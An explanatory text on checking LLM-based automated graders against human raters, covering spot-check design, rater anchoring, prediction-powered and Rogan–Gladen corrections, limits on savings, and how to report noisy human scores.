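Researchers can estimate a human rater's accuracy, h, by having two raters grade the same items. Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) published the figures needed for this in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*. They studied a chat assistant that looks up old conversations, and GPT-6.1 Terra marked its answers as correct or incorrect. Two people then graded a random sample of 100 answers without seeing the automated grades. Excluding the few answers that someone was unsure about, the two people agreed 92.7% of the time. If they were equally accurate, h² + (1 − h)² = 0.927, which makes h about 0.96. The automated grader agreed with one of them 92.9% of the time and with the other 90.6%, so its accuracy would be about 96% or 94%. With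 only 100 answers, either estimate could be off by five or six points.

Rater errors also limit agreement. If a rater is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, even a perfect grader should agree with that rater on only about 90% of items. Agreement of 97% would mean that the rater is right more often than that, or that the rater and the grader make the same mistakes. They might both trust confident text, or the rater might have seen the automated grade.

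All these formulas assume that every item has a true grade. Five of the disagreements in Knight's check concerned answers to a single question. In these answers, the assistant said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that included the correct answer. The automated grader accepted them because they contained the correct answer, while the human graders rejected them. Neither made a mistake. They applied different standards for what the benchmark should reward, and a larger sample would not settle which standard is right.

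For qualities such as likability, many items may have no true grade, so it makes more sense to compare the automated grader with a held-out rater than to estimate the grader's accuracy. Researchers can also limit the accuracy check to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a text completes its modus ponens argument.

### Which items to check

A simple random sample shows how often the grader is wrong overall, but it may contain very few of the items that matter. GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 gave the SKILL-MIX point for making sense to more than 90% of texts. A random sample of 20 would include, on average, fewer than two texts that were denied the point, which is too few to show whether the denials were right.

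Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a fixed number of items from each group. Veys, Gasco and Decorte (2026), in *Grading the Unannotated*, used it for a competition in matching job advertisements to a European catalogue of 13,939 skills. An open-weight language model graded how well a skill fitted a sentence from an advertisement, on a scale from 0 to 4, by answering up to four yes/no questions. Only about 1% of the sentence-skill pairs got past the first two questions, so a random sample of 280 would have contained about three of them. From each of the five datasets, Veys and colleagues instead took 12 pairs at each grade from 1 to 4 and 8 pairs graded 0. A human expert regraded all 280 without seeing the automated grades.

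The overall agreement in such a sample doesn't describe the whole dataset, because rare groups are overrepresented. Suppose a grader passes 9,000 outputs and fails 1,000, and raters check 50 of each. They find one wrong pass and ten wrong fails, or 11 errors in 100, but the estimated error rate over all outputs is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. In the skills study, the expert's grades matched the automated ones exactly on 59% of the sampled pairs (counting 3 and 4 as the same grade), but this isn't an estimate of the rate for the millions of pairs in the benchmark.

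The sample should also exclude any items that the researchers used to tune the grading prompt. Suppose they try ten prompts on 20 texts and choose the one that grades the most texts correctly. If each prompt is really 85% accurate and the prompts make independent errors, there is an 85% chance that the chosen prompt gets at least 19 texts right. Similar prompts tend to make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but researchers need new items to measure it. Yu and colleagues tuned the SKILL-MIX prompt on about 20 texts, so agreement on those texts would have been weak evidence. Veys and colleagues adjusted their prompts on pilot items and the validation data before the model graded the test data, and the expert's 280 pairs came from the test data.

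### Grading blind or judging the verdict

Raters can either grade an item themselves or look at the automated grade and say whether they accept it. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, used the second method for a system that writes long research reports. Five annotators with research experience read ten reports and marked the automated grader's score and explanation for each of 254 criteria as reasonable or unreasonable. They chose "reasonable" in 97.5% of their 1,270 judgments, and all five accepted the score on 88.6% of the criteria. Agreement between annotators, measured by AC1, was 0.95.

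The annotators' objections were almost unrelated to one another, even though these figures look impressive. The five annotators made 32 objections across 29 criteria, so on at least 26 of those criteria only one of them objected. Fleiss's kappa, calculated from the same counts, is between 0.02 and 0.07. Either nearly all the scores were fine and the objections were slips, or the annotators seldom noticed a bad score. The check can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers could have done so by planting some wrong scores among the real ones and counting how many the annotators caught.

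"Reasonable" is also a weak standard for testing Shi and colleagues' main finding, that a knowledge graph (a map of the facts collected so far) improves the reports. With GPT-5, the graph raised the average score from 51.17 to 53.08. Two slightly different scores for the same criterion can both be reasonable, so every score could pass the check even if the grader caused the two-point improvement. The ten reports came from the full system and a competitor, so the annotators saw none from the version without the graph.

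*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 615 questions from business school cases, with an automated grader that applies a rubric based on the instructor's solution. Three annotators with experience grading such cases wrote their own rubric for each question they checked before reading the model's answer. They graded the answer with that rubric, and only then saw the automated rubric and score.

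The annotators' blind grades had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the automated scores. Human and automated scores were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for pairs of annotators. Once the annotators had seen the automated scores, they called all but one of them (96%) acceptable or mainly acceptable, although most had been more than ten points from their own.

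This shows that a high acceptance rate reveals little about how people would have graded on their own. It doesn't prove that the automated scores swayed them, because "acceptable" is a looser standard than "within ten points", and the grader's explanation may have drawn their attention to something they had missed.

Patel and colleagues also based the blind part of the check on only ten answers, so the gap between 40% and 46.7% amounts to two comparisons out of 30. If we treat the ten answers as independent, a correlation of 0.54 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. They concluded only that the automated scores point in the same direction as human ones, and even that is uncertain.

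### How much does seeing a verdict sway raters?

Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect directly in an experiment where crowdworkers labelled themes in community conversations. Without suggestions, the workers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's F1 score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels had not changed. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Workers with suggestions did no worse on questions that tested whether they understood the task, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

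The themes were open to interpretation, so some of the adopted labels may have been improvements. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with right answers, in which 2,784 people reviewed greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. Reviewers caught 82% of the misspelt numbers and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of the errors they had to apply the written rules to find, even though the rules were on the screen.

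Every reviewer saw suggestions, so the study can't show how many of these errors people would have found unaided. But it suggests that a reviewer's approval is least informative where a rubric is hardest to apply. The reviewers also rejected slightly fewer suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure for each rejection. They rejected fewer correct suggestions but also caught fewer errors, so overall accuracy barely changed. A spot-check form that asks for reasons only when a rater disagrees may also reduce disagreement and make the automated grader look better.

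Studies with an unassisted group measure the harm more directly. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's judgment with its evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than unassisted raters on examples the model got wrong. Showing them two contrasting judgments seemed to prevent this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people the model's two best answers on 122 items where the model had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Offering alternatives may therefore keep raters from getting worse, but it helps them least on the errors a spot-check is supposed to find.

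People don't always defer to a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made their own identification, received advice from an AI, and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. The effect was weak or absent when experts did realistic tasks from their own field. Expert spot-checks may therefore be less affected by over-reliance than these crowdworker experiments suggest. But researchers who show raters the machine's verdict can't tell from the results how much it influenced the ratings, and hiding it takes little effort.

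Blind grades can also be reused. Veys and colleagues used their expert's 280 grades to test whether asking the model four separate questions worked better than asking it directly for a grade. The automated grades differed from the expert's by an average of 0.53 points with separate questions and 0.65 points with a single request for a grade and a reason. If the expert had only judged whether the automated grades were reasonable, this comparison would not have been possible, because each judgment would apply only to the grade the expert saw.

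A spot-check works best when raters grade blind first and see the automated verdict afterwards, which is the order Patel and colleagues used. Raters can then correct their own oversights, and the researchers can report both results.

### Who should grade, and how many raters?

A benchmark's authors know what the rubric is supposed to mean, so they make fewer mistakes in applying it, but they also hope for a particular result. In Beck's experiment, people with a favourable view of AI overlooked more errors than sceptics did, and researchers who have just built an automated grader may well think highly of it. Hiding both the automated grade and the system's name from raters removes much of this problem. Using outside raters also shows whether anyone else can apply the rubric as written.

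With only one human rater, it is hard to tell whether the automated grader is lenient or the rater is severe. In the skills study, the automated grade was higher than the human expert's on 29% of pairs and lower on 12%. Veys and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 regrade the pairs blind, and the automated grade was higher than Opus's on 47% and lower on 2%. Both comparisons suggest leniency, but the amount depends heavily on the rater. A second human expert would have shown how much of the 29% was due to the first expert's own standards.

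When there are several raters, it is better for them to grade mostly different items, with a small overlap for estimating h, because grading more items makes the estimate more precise, as it does for average scores. Suppose researchers can collect 300 grades from raters who are right 75% of the time, and the automated grader is 85% accurate. If each rater grades different items, the estimate of the automated grader's accuracy has a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points. If three raters grade each of 100 items and the majority decides, the standard error is about 6.4 points. However, if a study's result depends on a few particular grades, those items should have more than one rater.

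### Would the corrections change the conclusion?

An error in the automated grades matters only if it affects a claim. Patel's automated grader gave scores 6.4 percentage points higher than the annotators on average, which casts doubt on the claim that the best models score above 87%. It matters less for the 23-point improvement from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, provided that the grader was equally lenient with both. Similarly, Veys and colleagues left their scores uncorrected because the competition needed only the order of the skills for each sentence. This is sensible if the grader was equally lenient with every system, but their sample provides little evidence on that because it was stratified by dataset and grade rather than by system.

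Knight and colleagues tested the effect on their conclusion directly. Their assistant searches an archive of old conversations and adds passages to its prompt until the prompt is full. They wanted to know whether filtering out passages with low relevance scores would shorten the prompts. They set the filter's cutoff at the third-lowest score among the passages that had helped the assistant correct a wrong answer, so changing a few automated grades could move it.

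They had already found four responses that plainly didn't answer the question but were marked correct by the original grader, the same model that had written them. These four obvious errors were enough to show that the original grades were unreliable, so they had GPT-6.1 Terra regrade all 877 responses. This changed 94 grades, 84 of them from incorrect to correct.

Knight and colleagues had human raters check the random sample of 100, the 27 answers that had the most influence on the cutoff, and five that the automated grader had left unresolved. This came to 125 answers, since some belonged to more than one group. The raters did not know why each answer was included, and they discussed their disagreements without having seen the automated grades. Their final verdicts matched the grader's on 92 of 99 answers in the random sample, but on only 14 of the other 21 for which both sides gave a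 definite grade. A random sample alone would have overstated the grader's reliability on the answers that most influenced the cutoff.

The researchers then replaced the automated grades with the human ones and recalculated the cutoff. They repeated this for different readings of the rubric, including one that accepted the five disputed answers. The filter let through 1,082 of 1,192 passages with GPT-6.1 Terra's grades, and between 1,031 and 1,082 with the human corrections. In every version, it changed at most two of the 75 prompts, so the conclusion that the filter hardly mattered still held. If the human grades had raised the cutoff sharply, the filter might have changed many prompts, which would have overturned that conclusion.

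A second filter, based on another relevance score, was less stable. It changed 20 prompts with the automated grades, but between 8 and 19 with the human corrections. The check is also limited because passages that the automated grader had twice marked as unhelpful could reach the raters only through the random sample. If the grader had missed many helpful passages with low scores, the raters would have seen few of them.

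## How can a few human grades correct many automated ones?

Most researchers use a human spot-check only to decide whether to trust the automated grader. If the agreement looks good enough, they publish the automated average and discard the human grades. Kim, in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes using the human grades to estimate the average human grade, with the automated grades making that estimate more precise without more human grading.

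Patel and colleagues, for example, could subtract their automated grader's 6.4-point leniency from its scores and add the uncertainty of the correction to the error bars, rather than argue about whether the leniency is acceptable. With only ten answers checked, that uncertainty would be large, but readers would see it.

### The simplest correction

Suppose an automated grader has graded every item and people have graded a random sample of the same items. The simplest corrected estimate is:

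estimate = automated mean over all items + mean of (human grade − automated grade) over the checked items

In an invented example, an automated grader passes 76% of 2,000 outputs, and a rater grades 100 of them blind.

| | Rater passes | Rater fails |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grader passes | 68 | 12 |
| Automated grader fails | 2 | 18 |

The automated grader passed 80 of these 100 outputs and the rater passed 70, so human grades were 0.10 lower on average. The corrected estimate is 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66. This is lower than the 0.70 from the human grades alone because it adjusts for the sample, which happened to contain slightly too many outputs that the automated grader passes (80% instead of 76%).

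The estimate is unbiased because the average difference in a random sample is, over many possible samples, equal to the average difference over all items. The automated grades then cancel out:

automated mean + (human mean − automated mean) = human mean

The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the automated grader is, even if it grades each item by coin toss. With a grader that bad, though, the estimate would be noisier than one from the human grades alone.

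The variance of the estimate is roughly:

variance = variance of the differences ÷ items checked + variance of the automated grades ÷ all items

In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.037, compared with 0.046 for the 100 human grades alone. Without the automated grades, researchers would need about 150 human grades to get the same precision.

The correction has to apply to the number that researchers will publish. For SKILL-MIX, they would calculate it from the differences between human and automated verdicts on whether each text earned full marks, not from differences on single points. The distances that Yu and colleagues reported wouldn't allow either correction, because they don't show which grade was higher.

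### Giving a weak grader less weight

The simple correction can make an estimate worse if the automated grader predicts the human grades badly. A tuned version avoids this:

estimate = human mean of the checked items + λ × (automated mean over all items − automated mean over the checked items)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the automated grades. The best λ is close to the slope of a line that predicts human grades from automated ones. In the example the slope is 0.75, so the estimate is 0.70 + 0.75 × (0.76 − 0.80) = 0.67, with a standard error of 0.035. With the best λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human grades alone. Researchers have to estimate λ from the checked items, so this guarantee is only approximate in small samples.

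Statisticians call the simple version prediction-powered inference, or PPI, and the tuned version PPI++. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) presented an essentially equivalent method before the name PPI existed. The method reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%, because the automatic metrics of the time predicted human grades poorly.

Kim arrives at the same correction from research on missing data, by treating the items that nobody checked as items with missing human grades. One way to deal with missing grades is to predict them from the automated grades, which goes wrong if the predictions are biased. Another is to weight each observed grade by how unlikely it was to be observed, which goes wrong if those probabilities are incorrect. A doubly robust estimator combines the two and is valid if either one is right:

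estimate = mean of the predictions over all items + sum of ((human grade − prediction) ÷ probability of being checked) ÷ number of items

Here the probabilities are always right, because the researchers choose them. If they give every item the same chance of being checked and use the automated grade as the prediction, the general formula becomes the simple correction. The general formula also lets them check some kinds of item more often than others.

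### Correcting with the grader's error rates

Epidemiologists have long had a similar problem, because a screening test with known flaws gives the wrong figure for how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and some researchers now apply it to automated graders. It uses two error rates from the checked items. Sensitivity is the share of outputs passed by the rater that the automated grader also passes (68 of 70 in the example, or 0.97). Specificity is the share of outputs failed by the rater that the grader also fails (18 of 30, or 0.60). Then:

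estimate = (automated pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is 0.36 ÷ 0.57, or 0.63. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the estimated rates. The specificity in the example comes from only 30 outputs, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 0.06, larger than the 0.046 from using the human grades alone.

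In January 2026, Chen, Lu and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than even the simple prediction-powered one, unless the grader is perfect. For pass/fail grades, PPI++ and a maximum likelihood estimate that uses the same error rates as Rogan–Gladen are both as precise as any such method can be, so modelling a grader's errors does not in itself reduce precision. Rogan–Gladen loses precision because it uses the human grades only to estimate the error rates and ignores the direct evidence they give about the pass rate.

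Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They used 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged every comparison, and the corrections used a random 10% of the human votes. They repeated this for 1,000 random samples and checked how often a 90% interval contained the win rate from all the human votes.

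| Method | Average width of the interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected automated verdicts | Not comparable | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the grader's bias |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |
| Simple prediction-powered | 0.35 to 0.44 | Slightly more than 90% |
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 | About 90% |

A win rate has to be between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.76 wide is nearly useless. Even in the narrowest intervals, the automated verdicts seem to have added almost nothing, because by the usual formula the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would give a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide on their own. The corrections could remove the bias in the automated verdicts, but they couldn't make the verdicts better at predicting human votes. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that the verdicts explained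 only about 2% to 22% of the variance in those votes.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test of whether a system's failure rate is below a set limit. The test uses estimates of the automated grader's error rates and allows for the uncertainty in them, so that it wrongly approves an unsafe system at most about 5% of the time. It beats a test on the human grades alone only if the automated grader is good enough. By their formula, a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good outputs helps to show that a system with a 20% failure rate is below a limit of 25%. It doesn't help if the system's failure rate is 15%, because failures are then rarer and the grader's false alarms matter more.

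Prediction-powered tests usually detected safe systems more often than Feng and colleagues' test did, especially with poor graders. Both did worse than a test given the grader's true error rates, because estimating those rates from a small sample loses precision. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of that precision by restricting the error rates to a plausible range, which adds a little bias but reduces noise. The restriction lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped the items by the grader's confidence, and it helped most when there were few human grades.

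### How many human grades does a study need?

Kim turns the variance of the corrected estimate into a formula for planning a study. Suppose researchers would need n* human grades if they used no automated ones. They now plan to have N automated grades and to check a share π of those items by hand. The corrected estimate is as precise as n* human grades if:

N ÷ n* = 1 + ((1 − π) ÷ π) × (1 − R²)

R² is the squared correlation between the human grades and the best prediction of them from the automated grades. It is 0 if the automated grades are useless and 1 if they predict human grades perfectly. Since the number of human grades is n = π × N, the formula can also be written as:

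n = (1 − R²) ÷ (1 ÷ n* − R² ÷ N)

In Kim's main example, n* is 200, R² is 0.70, and there are 2,000 automated grades. The formula gives 0.30 ÷ (0.005 − 0.00035), or about 65 human grades, instead of 200.

More automated grades help less and less:

| Automated grades (N) | Human grades needed, if n* = 200 and R² = 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 70 |
| 2,000 | 65 |
| 20,000 | 61 |
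| Unlimited | 60 |

The minimum number of human grades needed is n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. Automated grades are nearly free, but past a few thousand of them, only a better automated grader or more consistent raters can further reduce the number of human grades needed.

An R² of 0.70 is also optimistic for open-ended outputs, since it requires a correlation of 0.84. Patel and colleagues' automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the annotators' blind grades. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, R² is about 0.29 and the floor is 142 human grades out of 200. That still reduces the human grading, and Kim is right that an automated grader can be useful in this role without agreeing closely with people, though it would need high agreement to replace most of the human grades.

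The formula requires R², which researchers usually have to estimate from a pilot. If a pilot of 30 items gives an R² of 0.70, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.85. If it is actually 0.50, a study planned with 65 human grades will be only as precise as one using 126 human grades alone, instead of the intended 200. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low R². If the guess is too high, the final estimate will be less precise than planned, but not biased.

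### Checking some kinds of item more often

An automated grader may predict human grades well on one criterion and badly on another. Kim shows that human grades are then more useful where the prediction is bad. The example has two groups of 500 items, with an R² of 0.80 in the first and 0.30 in the second, and n* is again 200. The plan that needs the fewest human grades has people grade 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, for a total of 94. A plan with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second is equally precise but takes 195.

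The second plan is a poor baseline because few people would check the easy group three times as often. Checking both groups at the same rate takes about 102 human grades by the same formula, so the best plan needs only 8 fewer. In Kim's other calculations, the gain is also modest. It reaches 12.9% when R² is 0.80 in one group and 0.10 in the other, but is barely 2% when the values are 0.60 and 0.30. A simple random sample is nearly as good unless the automated grader is almost useless for some of the items.

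### What noisy raters do to the savings

Kim assumes a single rater whose grades are the gold standard, and states that the framework doesn't address inconsistent raters. Feng and colleagues also leave noisy human labels for future work. This is a serious gap for open-ended outputs, because inconsistency among raters limits how much human grading any of these methods can save.

*Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022), a paper on machine translation, points out that automated scores can reduce only the variance from differences between items, not the noise from annotators.

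An automated grader's R² against single human grades therefore can't exceed the reliability of those grades. If reliability is 0.40, even a perfect automated grader would have an R² of only 0.40, and its floor would be 120 human grades (200 × 0.60).

| Reliability of a single human grade | Fewest human grades with a perfect automated grader, if n* = 200 |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 160 |
| 0.40 | 120 |
| 0.60 | 80 |
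| 0.80 | 40 |

Real automated graders do worse. If one's scores correlated at 0.80 with the average of unlimited human raters, its R² would be only 0.26 when the human grades had a reliability of 0.40, and the floor would be 149. This may partly explain why the automated verdicts helped so little in Chatbot Arena, where each vote came from one anonymous visitor.

Having several raters grade each checked item raises R², but it doesn't reduce the number of grades needed, because using the same number of grades on different items is at least as precise. Making the raters more consistent does reduce it. The 2018 study of automatic metrics found that asking people to edit a summary, instead of rating it on a scale, cut the normalised variance between annotators to a third.

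Differences in severity between raters also add error to the correction. Suppose the variances are the same as in the earlier example (0.04 for items, 0.01 for severity and 0.05 for noise), three raters share 100 checks, and a perfect automated grader has graded a huge number of items. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.024, but the true standard error is about 0.062. Another 900 checks by the same three raters would only reduce it to 0.058. Corrections therefore need many different raters too, except in comparisons where the same raters check both systems.

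### A correction toward the raters, right or wrong

These methods correct the automated grader's bias relative to the human raters who checked it, so any bias those raters have in common remains. Suppose an automated grader had flagged factual errors in 20% of the assertive outputs in Hosking and colleagues' study, close to the researchers' own 24.6%. Using the crowdworkers' grades to correct that estimate would have moved it to about 2%, and the confidence interval would have been narrow even though the estimate was wrong.

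The same mathematics can also be used when the cheap grades come from people instead of a model. Researchers could collect many grades from crowdworkers and correct them with a few from experts. This would give an unbiased estimate of the average expert grade, if that is the standard the researchers want.

### When the grader is no better than the system

The most discouraging result about these methods is in Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They asked how many human grades the best possible correction could save. For pass/fail grades, they proved that no unbiased method that works only from the two sets of scores can multiply the value of the human grades by more than:

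1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the human and automated grades, so this is Kim's floor in another form. They then proved that ρ² is at most one half if the automated grader agrees with the human verdict at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. In that case, even millions of automated grades can at most double the value of the human ones.

For example, suppose a system succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and the automated grader gives the wrong verdict on 10. At best, the grader flags all 10 failures and also flags 10 successes by mistake. Then ρ² is 0.44, so 100 human grades combined with the automated ones are worth at most 180 human grades alone. The gain is limited, even though the grader is right 90% of the time, because its mistakes are as common as the failures it is meant to detect.

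A grader that passed everything would also be right on 90 of these 100 tasks, but it would save no human grades at all.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on three benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, models graded one another by comparing answers, and the best possible gain stayed below two except when leading models graded the much weaker LLaMA-2-7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers nearly doubled the value of the experts' verdicts in some cases, but never fully. On TruthfulQA, the gain stayed below two even when the strongest model graded the weakest. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little.

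The proof doesn't depend on these models, which are old. It matters most when researchers test a new model that is as good as any available grader. A model that grades its own outputs, as GPT-4 did for SKILL-MIX, is an obvious concern.

The limit is weaker when grading is easier than doing the task. If the grader makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the system, the maximum gain rises from two to eight. For example, a model might be poor at writing a text that shows four skills but good at checking whether a modus ponens is complete. Rubrics and reference answers can also make grading easier. There is less reason to think grading is much easier for qualities like style or likability, and noise in the raters' grades limits the gain anyway.

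### Using one correction for several systems

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, report a much larger saving. They tested five systems on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using a cheap automated grader for every answer and an expensive one for a small share. When the expensive grader checked 5% of answers, their method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly at one fourteenth of the cost.

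This doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues. The 14-fold saving appears to be relative to checking every answer, rather than to making only as many checks as would give the same precision. An expensive grade cost 16 times as much as a cheap one, so grading all five systems with the expensive grader costs 80 units per prompt. Five cheap grades plus a 5% check of one system cost 5.8, and 80 ÷ 5.8 is about 14. The expensive grader was also GPT-5, not a person, and one model may well be easier for another to predict than a panel of people.

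Much of the saving comes from learning the correction on one system and using it for the others. This works only if the automated grader makes the same kinds of error on all of them. One of the five systems gave deliberately unhelpful answers, and the shared correction overrated it by 0.31. Landesberg and Narayan caught this with a small check of that system's answers, and they recommend such a check for every system before important decisions.

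Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a shared correction can fail badly. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large graded the answers. Gemma's true accuracy, measured against the benchmark's answer key, was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
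|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected automated grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one correction for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate corrections | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much larger and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large was far worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38), but the shared formula assumes it grades both equally well. PPI++ estimated the direction correctly but overstated the lead, perhaps partly because of which questions happened to be in the checked sample.

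Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them. A large difference is a clear warning against a shared correction, but a shared correction can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two values of J did not differ significantly and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

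Researchers therefore need human grades for some answers from every system to find out whether the same correction works for all of them. They can then use those grades to correct each system's automated grades separately, which removes much of the reason to share a correction.

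## Should highly variable human scores be withheld or published with their uncertainty?

More raters, a clearer rubric or a statistical correction can make many noisy evaluations usable. But sometimes the human scores still vary too much to answer the question after the grading is finished and the budget is spent. The researchers can then leave the scores out, publish the averages with error bars, or publish every rater's grades.

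The choice between withholding and publishing variable human scores matters most when human and automated scores rank two systems differently. In an invented example, an automated grader scores two chatbots, A and B, from 0 to 1. Three human raters also grade both, each using a separate random set of 100 prompts.

| Grader | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grader | 0.74 | 0.68 | +0.06 |
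| Rater 1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | +0.03 |
| Rater 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | +0.03 |
| Rater 3 | 0.52 | 0.67 | −0.15 |
| Mean of the three raters | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 |

The automated grader rates A higher than B, while the human raters on average rate B higher. But with only three raters, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.29 to +0.23.

### Leaving the scores out

The best argument for withholding is that readers trust human scores too much. If a paper reports 0.63 for A and 0.66 for B, others will write that humans prefer B, and few will include the interval. A noisy human average can also make a good automated grader look wrong, and here one rater's dislike of A would be enough to do that. The human scores that Yu and colleagues left out of their SKILL-MIX results covered only five texts, so they couldn't have been used to rank any systems.

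But if the researchers in the example leave out the human scores, readers see only that A leads by 0.06. Noise in the human scores is no evidence that the automated ones are right. The automated grader may just give higher scores to longer answers, and readers would not know that human graders had failed to confirm its ranking.

Withholding human scores does more damage when researchers decide to do it after seeing the results. Suppose an automated grader rates A above B, but people like the two equally, and the human estimate of A's lead has a standard error of 0.06. If many teams run this study and drop the human scores whenever they contradict the automated grader, about half will publish human scores. Those scores will all show A ahead, by about 0.05 on average, although the true lead is zero.

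Evaluators can have good reasons to discard grades, for example if raters received the wrong files. Such a reason applies whichever system won, and the paper can state it along with the number of grades lost. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, lists dangerous content, methods for attacking a model, and test questions that might end up in training data as reasons to withhold parts of an evaluation, but it does not list noise.

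### Publishing averages with error bars

ISED recommends maximum transparency by default and confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In the example, an interval from −0.29 to +0.23 means that the raters neither confirmed nor refuted A's lead. Anyone choosing between the chatbots would want to know that only the automated grader supports the claim that A is better.

Noisy results are also useful when combined. If ten independent teams each publish an estimate with a standard error of 0.06, their average has a standard error of about 0.02. This works only if the teams publish whatever they find.

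The main danger is an interval that is too narrow. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89% that reflects only the choice of questions. A similar interval for the chatbots would leave out the uncertainty from raters. If A's lead typically varies by about 0.3 from prompt to prompt, that interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.00. This looks almost like proof that people prefer B, and it would mislead readers more than withholding the scores would.

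An agreement coefficient helps readers judge the grades but can't replace the interval around a score. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports agreement unusually well. Three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and their Fleiss's kappa was 0.428, with an interval from 0.412 to 0.444. The paper also reports kappa by topic, from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts.

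That much detail lets readers check the interpretation. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of report pairs, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit for a model trained on their choices. As with other noisy grades, the real limit is probably higher, because if every pair were equally disputed, a model that always picked the more popular report would match a single expert about 83% of the time.

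### Publishing every grade

In the example, two raters slightly preferred A and the third strongly preferred B, which readers can see from the individual grades but not from the average or the interval. Perhaps the third rater penalised a recurring feature of A that the others tolerated. The researchers can ask the rater, and readers who share that dislike can take it into account. Three raters are too few to show whether the third rater's view is unusual or shared by a third of all users.

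Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes safety tests in which experts worked with the model on scenarios for chemical or biological attacks and rated how much it helped, from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on that scale. A third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. The mean of these three ratings is 2, which stands for help that saves an expert meaningful time, but none of the three experts chose that rating.

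The card plots one dot per expert, so readers can see the split. They can't tell what caused it, because each expert rated a scenario he or she had developed with the model. The third expert may have been stricter, chosen a harder scenario or asked worse questions.

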